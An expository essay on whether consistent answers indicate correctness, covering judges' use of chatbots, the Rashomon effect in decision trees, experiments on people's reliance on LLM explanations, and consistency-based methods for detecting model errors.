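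Newsom gave two reasons for finding the small variation in answers reassuring. First, companies set their chatbots to vary their answers because most users want some variety. Second, he compared the answers to survey responses. If you asked everyone in the country what the phrase means, no two people would use exactly the same words, but their answers would share a common core, which Newsom takes to be the ordinary meaning. On this view, a little variation makes the models more useful for finding that meaning. He added that wildly different answers would have lowered his confidence.

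Much of the disagreement between the judges comes from what they asked for. An investment's growth over a fixed period is a single number, so at most one of Copilot's three figures can be exactly right, while a definition can take many forms without being wrong. Newsom also had an explanation for the variation and could compare the 30 answers with Rosenbaum's separate analysis, which combined dictionary definitions of the two words and reached much the same meaning. Schopf wrote that the court had "no objective understanding as to how Copilot works", and his opinion contains no independent calculation to compare with the three figures.

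Schopf was thus in the position of Turney's user, who receives an answer and can't see where it came from. Newsom started in the same position, and he first reacted much as the engineers did. His confidence returned once he had an explanation and an independent check. Two judges prove nothing about users in general, but Newsom is a real example of a user whose trust does not rest only on consistent answers. Lee and See's account allows for such users, while Turney's second premise, as reconstructed earlier, rules them out.

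Newsom's critics think he was reassured too easily. *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how they asked ChatGPT his earlier question, whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, 100 times. ChatGPT answered yes 68 times, no 18 times, and 14 times that it could be landscaping under certain conditions. In another test, they told ChatGPT that its "yes" was incorrect, asked again and got "no".

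These answers differ in substance, whereas Newsom's 30 definitions differed mostly in style, probably because he asked a different kind of question. A model can define "physically restrained" without addressing whether the term applies when a robber never touches the cashier, but a question about a trampoline requires it to answer yes or no. Newsom acknowledged that he had asked for a general meaning and that other researchers ask models to apply a term to the facts of a case. His result therefore doesn't show that the models would have consistently given the same answer to the question the court had to decide.

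The critics also reject the comparison with a survey. Each chatbot runs on one model with one set of training data, so in their view 100 answers are 100 versions of one opinion, not the views of 100 people. Newsom could reply that the training data contains the writing of many people, and that a model that answers yes 68% of the time may reflect a real division in how those people use the word. But companies also adjust their models after that training, using ratings from much smaller groups, which could move the percentage far from actual usage. Only a comparison with a survey of real speakers would settle the point, and neither Newsom nor the post reports one.

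## Why readable rules and explanations do not settle the doubt

Judge Newsom regained his confidence in chatbots partly because he could explain why their answers varied. The factory engineers could read each decision tree but could not see why the algorithm had produced that tree instead of another. This is the most likely reason Turney says users treat an algorithm as an oracle even when its rules are easy to understand.

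That would hardly matter if only one tree fitted the data well, but there can be a very large number of them.

### How many trees fit equally well

Many different rules can have about the same error rate. Breiman (2001), a statistician who helped develop decision trees, named this problem the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling*, after the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories.

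Breiman's simplest example is a formula that predicts an outcome from five of 30 recorded variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the lowest. The three formulas he gives as illustrations use 14 variables in total, and only one variable appears in more than one formula. All three are easy to read, but each implies that a different set of variables matters.

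He found the same with trees. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error on new cases. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting values and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, developed the first method for listing every near-best tree for a data set. They score a tree *t* by its errors and its size, and a lower score is better:

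score(*t*) = share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

A tree counts as near-best if its score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score. For a data set on reoffending by criminal defendants, with λ = 0.005 and ε = 0.15, there were about 10¹² such trees, far too many for a person to read.

A margin of 15% is fairly loose. If the best tree scores 0.30, the list includes trees that score up to 0.345, and a tree of the same size with that score misclassifies 4.5 more cases in every hundred. Some of the trees may also give identical answers despite looking different. But even two trees, let alone a trillion, would leave an engineer unsure of the cause if the machine is at fault according to one and the supplier according to the other.

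Under the Rashomon effect, many decision trees perform almost equally well, but they can still be a tiny fraction of the possible trees. With ten yes-or-no attributes and up to four levels of questions, more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees are possible. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) note in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that the near-best trees in such a case may number more than 10¹², which would be about one in a billion of the possible trees.

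Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the effect comes from noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes that the recorded data cannot explain. When noise prevents any rule from predicting well, many rules predict about equally well. The effect may be weaker in tasks such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the picture determines the right answer. Predicting chip yields is probably closer to the noisy case.

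Rudin sees an advantage in having many accurate rules, because some of them are likely to be simple. When she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than a simple formula. Because the formula was simple, her team could discuss the results with the power company's engineers, whose comments helped fix problems in the data.

The engineer can also use a full list of near-best trees to answer part of the question. Xin and colleagues use such a list to calculate how much each variable matters across the trees. If the machine matters a great deal in every one of them, its place in this month's tree is unlikely to be an accident. If some of the trees don't use it, the engineer can't tell from the records whether it matters. Even a variable that matters in every tree may not be a cause, since it could just be a good predictor of the real cause.

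Arslan and colleagues' method is up to about 100 times faster than the earlier one and lists the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after the first few hundred and choose one. The user might prefer a tree that matches what they already believe. That may be sensible, but the match is not new evidence that their beliefs are right, because they chose the tree for it.

### One hundred imitations of the same model

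An algorithm's choice among near-equal trees can depend heavily on chance. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, tested this with distillation, a common way to explain a system that is too complex to read. The complex system was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, in this case 200. Distillation trains a single, readable tree to imitate the forest:

1. Generate new cases by slightly altering the real ones at random.
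2. Record the forest's answer to each new case.
3. Train one tree on these cases and answers.

Zhou and colleagues kept the forest fixed and repeated the procedure 100 times on each of eight data sets, generating new cases each time. The trees had six layers, counting the root. On five of the data sets, all 100 trees were different. On the other three, there were 99, 93 and 70 different trees.

One of the data sets contained patients' answers to an 88-question survey used to screen for severe depression. A tree can shorten this survey to at most five questions per patient. All 100 trees for this data set were different, so the questions a patient was asked, or the cut-offs applied to the answers, would depend partly on which random cases the computer had generated.

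The result is less extreme than it sounds, because two trees counted as different if even one question or cut-off differed. A six-layer tree can contain 31 questions. If each question came out the same 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole tree would recur only 0.95³¹, or about 20%, of the time. If each came out the same 80% of the time, the whole tree would recur about once in a thousand repetitions. The 100 trees could therefore have shared most of their questions, especially near the top, where trees vary less.

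Whether this variation matters depends on what the tree is for. If a clinic discards the forest and uses the tree to make its predictions, the tree accurately describes how those predictions are made, even if chance helped to shape it. But Zhou and colleagues argue that anyone who uses the tree to learn about the forest needs a tree that would come out the same if it were built again. Their method, which generates more cases wherever two questions are nearly tied, reduced the number of different trees to between 4 and 41.

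The engineers needed this kind of repeatability too, because they wanted to learn about the factory and not just about the tree.

### Should extracted rules be the same every time?

Neural network researchers have disagreed about this. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly. Rule extraction is the attempt to derive readable rules from the network. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned that neural networks might not reach their full potential without some way to explain them. *Understanding the data*, an overview that refers readers to their survey, lists four aspects of rule quality: accuracy, fidelity to the network, comprehensibility and consistency.

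Consistency here means that an algorithm produces similar rules each time it runs on the same problem. Zhou and colleagues give the clearest reason for requiring it. They write that it is reasonable to regard an explanation as spurious if it could change by chance while the prediction stays the same. Turney gives another reason when he argues for using stable rules to monitor a factory.

Johansson, König and Niklasson (2007), in *Inconsistency*, argue that researchers overvalue consistency. In their first experiment, they could normally extract several different rule sets from the same group of neural networks, all with high and similar accuracy. "Why should one specific rule set be considered superior?" they ask. They consider having several accurate and readable descriptions of the same relationship an advantage.

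Their second experiment used the variation to estimate probabilities. If 100 extracted trees classify a batch of wafers and 80 of them predict low yield, a simple estimate of the probability of low yield is 80%. Counting predictions would add nothing if the algorithm had produced the same tree 100 times, because all the predictions would be identical.

Turney might accept much of this. He says that stability is not always desirable, and gives the example of someone who wants every rule that fits the data. The two sides also agree that several rule sets can fit equally well, but they disagree about whether an extraction method should have to choose one.

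Johansson and colleagues ask a good question, but it is also a reason not to show users a single rule set. If nothing makes that rule set better than the others, users have no reason to treat it as the explanation. The advantage that Johansson and colleagues describe requires users to see the other rule sets and know that they are alternatives. The engineers did see several trees, but they saw them as a series of conflicting answers to one question.

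Consistency alone doesn't solve the problem either. If machine 3 and supplier X always appear together in the records, an algorithm that breaks exact ties alphabetically will choose "machine" over "supplier" every month. The engineers would see a stable tree and might well trust it, although the records contain no evidence to blame the machine rather than the supplier.

### Explanations from language models

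Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, but the explanation is more text from the same model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that these explanations give reasons to think an answer is correct but do not necessarily reflect how the model arrived at it. In this respect a chatbot's user is worse off than the engineers, because a decision tree is at least the actual rule behind its predictions.

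To prepare their experiment, Kim and colleagues chose an answer to each question, sometimes a wrong one, and asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct. ChatGPT produced justifications for right and wrong answers alike. The researchers say that these resembled what it writes when someone simply asks the question.

They then gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, along with responses from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and nobody told participants which. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered each one correctly. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

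| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without links, adding an explanation raised the rate at which participants followed Theta's answers from 67% to 78% when Theta was right and from 78% to 83% when it was wrong. The first increase is larger, but Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two. Participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers deliberately chose questions that people tend to get wrong.

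Links helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones better than explanations did. Without an explanation, links made participants more likely to give Theta's answer when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. But participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time when they could.

People rated the explanations of wrong answers about as highly as those of right answers. Without links, the average rating for how well a response justified its answer was 5.51 out of 7 when Theta was wrong and 5.52 when it was right. When Theta gave a wrong answer without links, adding an explanation also cut the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

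A good explanation may therefore keep users from asking again and finding out that the answer changes.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Sometimes ChatGPT changed its answer when a participant asked the same or a similar question, much like the situation Turney described. One participant said that ChatGPT "doesn't answer these simple questions consistently, I don't trust it as much", and gave a different answer from ChatGPT's. Another saw it change the date of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, questioned it further and reached the right answer. These are individual cases, but in both the inconsistency made the user more careful.

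In the main experiment, three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One response put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants gave Theta's wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. These percentages combine responses with and without links.

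The comparison is weak because the experimenters did not assign the contradictions, which happened to arise in three responses. Participants who saw a contradiction were therefore also answering different questions from those who did not. All three contradictory explanations also contained the facts needed to work out the right answer, so some people may have used those facts to correct the answer without losing any trust in Theta. About seven in ten of those who saw a contradiction still gave the wrong answer.

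Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, fixed the first of these problems. In August 2025, they gave 604 people questions from the same set and explanations from the same fictional assistant. This time they randomly assigned consistent and contradictory explanations to the questions, for both right and wrong answers. In one contradictory response, the assistant correctly said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but added that diving in the area was completely banned.

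Participants gave Theta's answer 85.2% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 62.3% when it contradicted itself. Whether the answer was right had no reliable effect on how often they gave it. This is much better evidence that contradictions reduce reliance, and the effect is large. The experiment doesn't show that contradictions help people rely on the right answers, because they were equally common in explanations for right and wrong answers.

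Some participants had first watched a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines and described how they generate text. They gave Theta's answer 87.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent but only 57.0% when it was contradictory, a significantly larger drop than among people who had watched no video. A little technical knowledge seems to have made people more sensitive to inconsistency, whereas Turney thought that stability mattered most to users who do not understand how an algorithm works. But a short video gives people far less than a real understanding of the system, and it may just have made them more cautious.

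In both experiments, the contradiction was within a single response, not between the answers to two wordings of a question.

### When the explanation changes but the answer does not

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, studied a case more like the factory's, where the predictions held up while the reasons kept changing. Participants made a series of decisions with advice from an AI model, which the researchers updated halfway through. Every group received the same recommendations, but the explanations changed more for some groups than for others. In one experiment, people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. In the other, they predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay loans, where they could draw on more common knowledge.

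People noticed the new explanations in both experiments, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often people adopted the AI's recommendations. In the loan experiment, people's reported trust did change, depending on whether the new explanations matched common knowledge better or worse than the old ones.

This suggests that the engineers may have reacted less to change itself than to a conflict with their belief that the causes of low yield were fairly constant. Someone judging mushrooms has no such belief. The comparison is imperfect, because people may expect an updated model to give new explanations and may even take them as a sign of improvement, whereas the engineers believed they were looking at much the same process.

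### Reading one tree or several

Turney was right that a readable rule does not explain why the algorithm produced it, as the lists of near-best trees and the 100 imitations of one forest show. The experiments give less support to the idea that users keep doubting a system whose output they can understand. Most participants took a fluent explanation as a reason to accept the answer, even when the answer was wrong, and became more sceptical when the explanation contradicted itself.

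None of these experiments gave people several decision trees to read, so the engineers remain the only direct example. For comparison, Breiman recalls studying delays in criminal cases in the late 1970s and showing a group of Colorado judges a large decision tree. One branch singled out District N for its longer delays. As he left, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

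The judge understood the tree, and it agreed with what he already believed. Breiman does not say whether a slightly different sample of cases would have produced the same branch, and the judge could not tell from a single tree. The engineers could also read their trees, but they had more than one to compare.

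## What disagreement and agreement show about correctness

The factory engineers could compare several trees, and a chatbot user can compare the answers to several wordings, but neither has an answer key. If a question has only one correct answer and two answers to it differ, at least one is wrong. Matching answers are less informative, since they may all be wrong.

### The least error that disagreement implies

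Suppose a tester puts many questions to a system in two wordings, and the two answers differ for a share *d* of the questions. If each question has one correct answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong every time they differ. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the error rates for the two wordings. Then

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *d*, so the mean error rate is at least *d*/2.

If a system answers 100 questions in two wordings each and disagrees with itself on 20 of them, at least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong, so its mean error rate is at least 10%. The rate could be much higher, because the system may have given the same wrong answer twice to the other 80 questions. With yes-or-no questions, exactly one of two conflicting answers is right, so the mean error rate is between 10% and 90%.

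With no disagreement at all, the minimum is zero and the system could have any accuracy, like the algorithm that always predicts "normal yield".

A similar rule works for any number of wordings. At most one answer is correct, so the share of wrong answers is at least 1 minus the share of the most common answer. If five wordings of a maths problem produce 12, 12, 12, 15 and 14, at least 40% of the answers are wrong. If the correct answer is 14, 80% are wrong.

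Faghih and colleagues published enough detail to compare both minimums with the actual error. For maths problems, they recorded how often different wordings led to different numbers and how often the numbers were right.

| Model and test | Half the disagreement rate | 1 minus the commonest answer's share | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, school maths | 5% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1, harder maths | 2.5% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
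| Qwen-3 0.6B, school maths | 21% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3 8B, harder maths | 22.5% | 40.0% | 73.4% |

The rule for several wordings gets closer to the truth in every row, but considerable error remains. That error comes from problems where a wrong answer was more common than the right one, and it amounts to 33 percentage points for Llama-3 8B.

### Why one disagreement outweighs one agreement

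A user with only one pair of answers can't calculate a rate, but can still update their opinion of the source. Suppose the user thinks there is an 80% chance that a source is good, meaning it answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a 20% chance that it guesses and is right half the time. The user asks one question in two wordings, and an error in one answer doesn't make an error in the other more likely. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 such sources.

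| | Answers match | Answers differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 724 | 76 | 800 |
| Guessing sources | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| All sources | 824 | 176 | 1,000 |

A good source contradicts itself with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, and a guessing source does so half the time. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

P(good | answers differ) = 76/176 ≈ 0.43

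P(good | answers match) = 724/824 ≈ 0.88

One disagreement lowers the probability that the source is good from 0.80 to 0.43, while one agreement raises it only to 0.88. Disagreement has the larger effect because a guessing source is about five times as likely as a good one to contradict itself. A good source is less than twice as likely as a guessing one to give matching answers, since guesses on a yes-or-no question match half the time.

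Asking a reworded question also helps the user judge the first answer. That answer has an 86% chance of being right before the second question, which rises to 94% if the second answer matches it and falls to 50% if it doesn't. So a user of Turney's oracle who loses trust after one contradiction may be reasoning well, at least if the oracle resembles the sources in this example.

Agreement is stronger evidence when guesses rarely match. If each question has ten possible answers and a guessing source picks one at random, a match raises the probability that the source is good to 0.97. Five matching answers to five wordings of a yes-or-no question raise it to 0.98. These figures hold only if errors are independent. If a guessing source instead repeats its first answer to a second wording 90% of the time, the probability that the source is good is 0.80 after a match and 0.79 after a contradiction,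 so the user learns almost nothing about the source from either. The contradiction still proves that one answer is wrong, because the *d*/2 rule holds whether or not errors are independent.

### When both answers share an error

One model answers both wordings, so whatever caused an error in one answer may well cause the same error in the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. It follows from the definition of correlation, so it applies equally to one model's yes-or-no answers to two wordings:

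P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The table assumes a 10% error rate for each wording.

| Correlation of errors | Answers differ | Both answers wrong | Share of matching answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 12.6% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
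| 0.6 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Accuracy is 90% in every row. As the correlation rises, the system looks more stable and its matching answers become less trustworthy.

Real models' errors cluster in this way. GPT-4.1 gave wrong answers to 10.3% of the school maths wordings. If those errors had been unrelated, about 18% of pairs of wordings would have had one right answer and one wrong answer. Faghih and colleagues report 8%, although their formula understates the figure somewhat. Some problems are presumably hard for the model whatever the wording.

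A tester without an answer key might hope to use the agreement rate as an estimate of accuracy. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) shows when this works for a classifier and a set of others that check it. For two wordings of yes-or-no questions, the relationship is:

accuracy on wording 1 − agreement rate = *e*₂ − 2 × P(both wrong).

Agreement equals accuracy on wording 1 only if exactly half of the errors on wording 2 are also errors on wording 1. Agreement understates accuracy when the overlap is smaller and overstates it when the overlap is larger. Even when agreement equals accuracy, it doesn't show which answers are correct. In the paper's example, two classifiers each get two of four cases right and agree on two, so accuracy and agreement are both 50%, but in one of the two cases where they agree, both are wrong.

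Asking a different model can give a more independent answer, but both models may still make the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. In some tests, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. When the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their text, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers used another way of reading the verdicts.

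Gorbett and colleagues also tested a check that catches some shared errors without an answer key. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Testing with paraphrases of a single claim would miss this error, because a model that answers "yes" to everything gives consistent answers. The check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text answers. It can't detect the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those two answers are consistent with each other.

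### Errors that a model repeats

Some researchers use variation between runs to detect wrong answers. A well-known measure is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues applied it to false or made-up answers in the journal *Nature* in 2024. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Ask a model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
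2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Calculate the share *p* of the answers in each group.
4. Add up −*p* ln *p* over the groups.

If ten answers all have the same meaning, their entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if each has a different meaning, it is 2.30. The method treats answers with high entropy as more likely to be wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats. They took a model's most probable answer to a question and sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong, they called it a self-consistent error when all 15 others had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

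They scored error detectors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate these wrong answers as safer than right ones, some of which varied.

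This failure is partly built into the test, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that showed no variation. The results for other detectors are more informative. One of these is a probe, a small neural network that learns to recognise wrong answers from a model's internal activity. Even when the researchers trained and tested the probe on the same data set, it scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors but only 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. The model's internal activity is therefore also more similar to that of correct answers when its errors are self-consistent.

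Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Asking again would therefore reveal a smaller share of the larger models' errors. The models date from 2024, and the study repeated only one wording of each question, so some of the self-consistent errors might have changed with a different wording.

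A second model often does not repeat the first model's errors. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding evidence from a second model improved the probes' performance on repeated errors in every test. These results look more hopeful than those from Gorbett and colleagues, but the tasks differed. Two models that misjudge a true-or-false claim must agree, but two models that get an open question wrong may still disagree because it has many possible wrong answers.

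*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) also proposes using a second model to catch the first model's confident errors. The method feeds the first model's answer to the second and measures how improbable each token is under the second model. The second model does not have to generate its own answer.

### Which kind of consistency predicts correctness best

Repeating a question and rewording it are both ways to test an answer. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compares them with cross-contextual consistency, a method that leaves the question unchanged but puts a sentence on the same topic before it. For example, a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 comes after the sentence "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career", which doesn't help answer it.

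They sampled 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with an added sentence, then measured how much the distribution of answers shifted. A small shift gives a high consistency score. The table shows the average AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, for 16 models.

| Test | Added sentence | Repeated question | Paraphrases | Model's stated confidence |
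|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| Long factual texts | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| Programming | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| Obscure facts | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| School statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

All three kinds of consistency predicted correctness better than the model's stated confidence, which was close to useless. Consistency with the added sentence did best on every test. Consistency across paraphrases did slightly worse than consistency across repeats of the same question. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because language models often write the paraphrases and can change the meaning by accident. If so, paraphrases that had been strictly checked for changes in meaning might do better.

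How well consistency predicted correctness depended more on the subject than on the method. Consistency was a good guide in arithmetic but little better than chance in school statistics. Wu and colleagues found a sizeable cluster of statistics questions on which the models were less accurate but more consistent than the median. The models may share misconceptions about those topics, and a user who reworded such a question would probably get the same wrong answer.

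A high consistency score also can't be read as the probability that an answer is right. On obscure facts, the average gap between the score and the share of right answers was 41 percentage points for paraphrases and 17 for the added sentence. Most models got most of these questions wrong, so even fairly consistent answers were often false.

Within the Llama and Mistral families, consistency across contexts was generally more closely linked to correctness in larger models. This result and the finding that repeated errors persist in larger models could both hold, because adding a sentence may change some wrong answers that repeating the question does not, and small models may often give unstable answers even when they are right. Nobody has yet compared the two effects on the same questions and models.

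### Inconsistent witnesses

Courts face the same problem with witnesses. Inconsistency is the reason people most often give for discrediting others, according to *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* (Fisher, Vrij and Leins, 2013). *The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony* (Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell, 2009) discusses how lawyers use it against witnesses. US juries are told to treat consistency as a critical factor, according to In-Mind's *Seeing and Believing*, which adds that inconsistencies appear whenever anyone relies on memory.

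A witness who says a car was red and later says it was blue has made at least one error. Logic alone can't determine whether the rest of the testimony is also less accurate.

Brewer, Potter and colleagues (1999), in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, compared people's beliefs about witness consistency with how well it predicted accuracy. Potential jurors rated statements that conflicted with earlier ones as the strongest sign of inaccuracy. In a second study, witnesses watched a film of a robbery and gave two interviews, two weeks apart. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10% of the variation in overall accuracy, a correlation of at most about 0.32. The number of contradictions and the overall level of agreement predicted accuracy better together than either did alone. But a witness's consistency on one aspect of the robbery did not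 predict accuracy on the others.

The kind of inconsistency also matters. According to a guide for interviewers from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, only certain types are associated with a higher likelihood of memory error. For instance, a witness who adds a detail in the second interview has not contradicted the first, and the same is true of a chatbot whose second answer is simply longer.

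These results weaken the assumption that a source is equally good at every question. The example with good and guessing sources relied on it, so a contradiction on one question lowered the probability of a right answer on all the others. Language models, like witnesses, are more reliable on some questions than others. GPT-4.1 was far less stable on obscure facts than on school maths, so a contradiction about an obscure fact is weak evidence about its arithmetic. Users who distrust all of a chatbot's answers after one contradiction may be making the same mistake as jurors who dismiss a witness's whole account. The comparison is loose because witnesses forget things over two weeks, whereas a trained model doesn't.

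### Consistency as a sign of skill

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, found a closer link between consistency and accuracy, but it then disappeared. They gave people 60 seconds to look at a text and another 60 to estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared in it. Each person did this for two texts, knowing that the letter appeared equally often in both. The correct count was 233.

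Seventy-two people did the task with pay for accuracy alone. Those whose two estimates were further apart also tended to have larger total errors (a correlation of 0.429). Some of this link is arithmetic. If the true number is *T* and the estimates are *a* and *b*, then

|*a* − *T*| + |*b* − *T*| ≥ |*a* − *b*|.

When two estimates of the same quantity differ, their average distance from the truth is at least half the gap between them, just as mean error is at least half the disagreement rate. For example, estimates of 200 and 260 must be off by at least 30 on average.

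Another 64 people did the same task but knew somebody would judge their consistency. Each of 32 judges saw only the gap between the two estimates made by each of two people, then chose one person for a further task. The chosen person received a prize of ten euros, and the judge's pay depended on how well that person did. Three-quarters of the judges chose the more consistent person.

The people hoping for the prize evidently expected this. The average gap between their estimates was 17.3, compared with 53.8 in the group without judges. But the gap was no longer detectably related to accuracy. Someone with a poor first estimate could look skilled by giving nearly the same number again. Falk and Zimmermann later published this line of work as *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*.

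Consistency was thus a useful sign of skill only while nobody had a reason to fake it. Something similar can happen with language models, without any motive on the model's part. If a company selects or trains models to give the same answer every time, users can infer less from their consistency.

### Questions with more than one right answer

The *d*/2 rule holds only if each question has one correct answer, both wordings ask for it, and the system answers both times. If a chatbot answers one wording and replies "I don't know" to the other, its response has changed, but the change doesn't prove an error. The rule also fails if the correct answer changes between the two questions, as when a user asks who the current head of state is just before and just after a succession.

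Many questions have several acceptable answers. "Queens" and "New York City" both correctly answer where Richard Feynman was born, and a request for a good novel has thousands of reasonable answers. Faghih and colleagues note that variation can even be desirable in summaries and creative writing. A tester can still apply the rule to narrower points, such as whether two summaries give the same date for an event.

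Numerical estimates need a tolerance. If an answer counts as right when it is within *t* of the true value, two right answers can differ by as much as 2*t*, and only a larger gap proves that at least one is wrong. The three figures that Copilot gave Judge Schopf's court can't all be exact, but all three could be within 0.2% of the truth.

Questions about usage or taste may have no single correct answer. If English speakers are divided over whether installing a trampoline is "landscaping", a chatbot that always said "yes" would be more stable than one whose answer varied, but it would hide the division. There is no correct answer to which of two songs is better, so disagreement between two replies can't show that either is wrong.

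The rule linking disagreement to error also covers only the inputs on which a tester measured the disagreement. Turney deliberately measures agreement on generated inputs that may never occur in the factory. The tree that blames machine 3 and the tree that blames supplier X disagree on half of the generated inputs, so their error rates on those inputs would average at least a quarter. Yet both trees may be right about every real batch. The engineers therefore couldn't conclude that either tree predicted badly just because the two differed.

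But they were reading the trees to find out what caused low yield, and the conflict was evidence about that. If low yield had one main cause that stayed the same, two trees that pointed to different causes couldn't both have been right about it. Each tree could have been partly right, though, if the machine and the supplier both contributed.

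## Ways to make answers more stable, and what they cost

Stability alone is easy to achieve, because a system can give the same answer to every question. Removing variation without adding errors or hiding existing ones is harder.

### Turney's three ways

Turney lists three ways to make a learning algorithm more stable. The first is to give it more data, because chance matters less in a large sample. Suppose the machine question sorts an average of two more batches out of 200 correctly than the supplier question, and this lead has a standard deviation of six across samples. The supplier question will then come out ahead in about 37% of samples. With 20,000 batches, the average lead is 200 and the standard deviation is only 60, so the supplier question will almost never come out ahead.

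Few factories can collect 100 times as many records, and by the time they do, the oldest records may describe a process that has since changed. More data also can't separate the effects of machine 3 and supplier X if the two always appear together, even with 20,000 batches.

The second way is to strengthen the algorithm's bias. An algorithm has a strong bias if it considers only a few possible rules, or if it favours one rule until the evidence strongly supports another. For example, it might choose the machine rule unless the supplier rule is right in at least 70% of the cases where the two disagree. Small differences between samples will then rarely change the tree, even if the supplier is at fault. Turney concludes that strengthening a bias always raises stability, whichever rule it favours.

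A very strong bias makes the tree stable, but not every increase in bias makes it more stable. Suppose the machine question leads the supplier question by about 20 batches in nearly every sample. A built-in bonus of 20 for the supplier question would create a near-tie, and the tree would start changing from month to month. A bonus of 40 would make it stable again, but with the less accurate question at the root.

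Turney accepts a slight bias away from the truth if the gain in stability is greater than the loss of accuracy. But he doesn't say how many points of stability are worth one point of accuracy, and he lists how to combine the two as an unsolved problem. The right balance presumably depends on the job. Engineers might give up a little accuracy for a steadier decision tree if they use it to watch for changes in the factory, but they have no reason to if they only want to predict bad batches.

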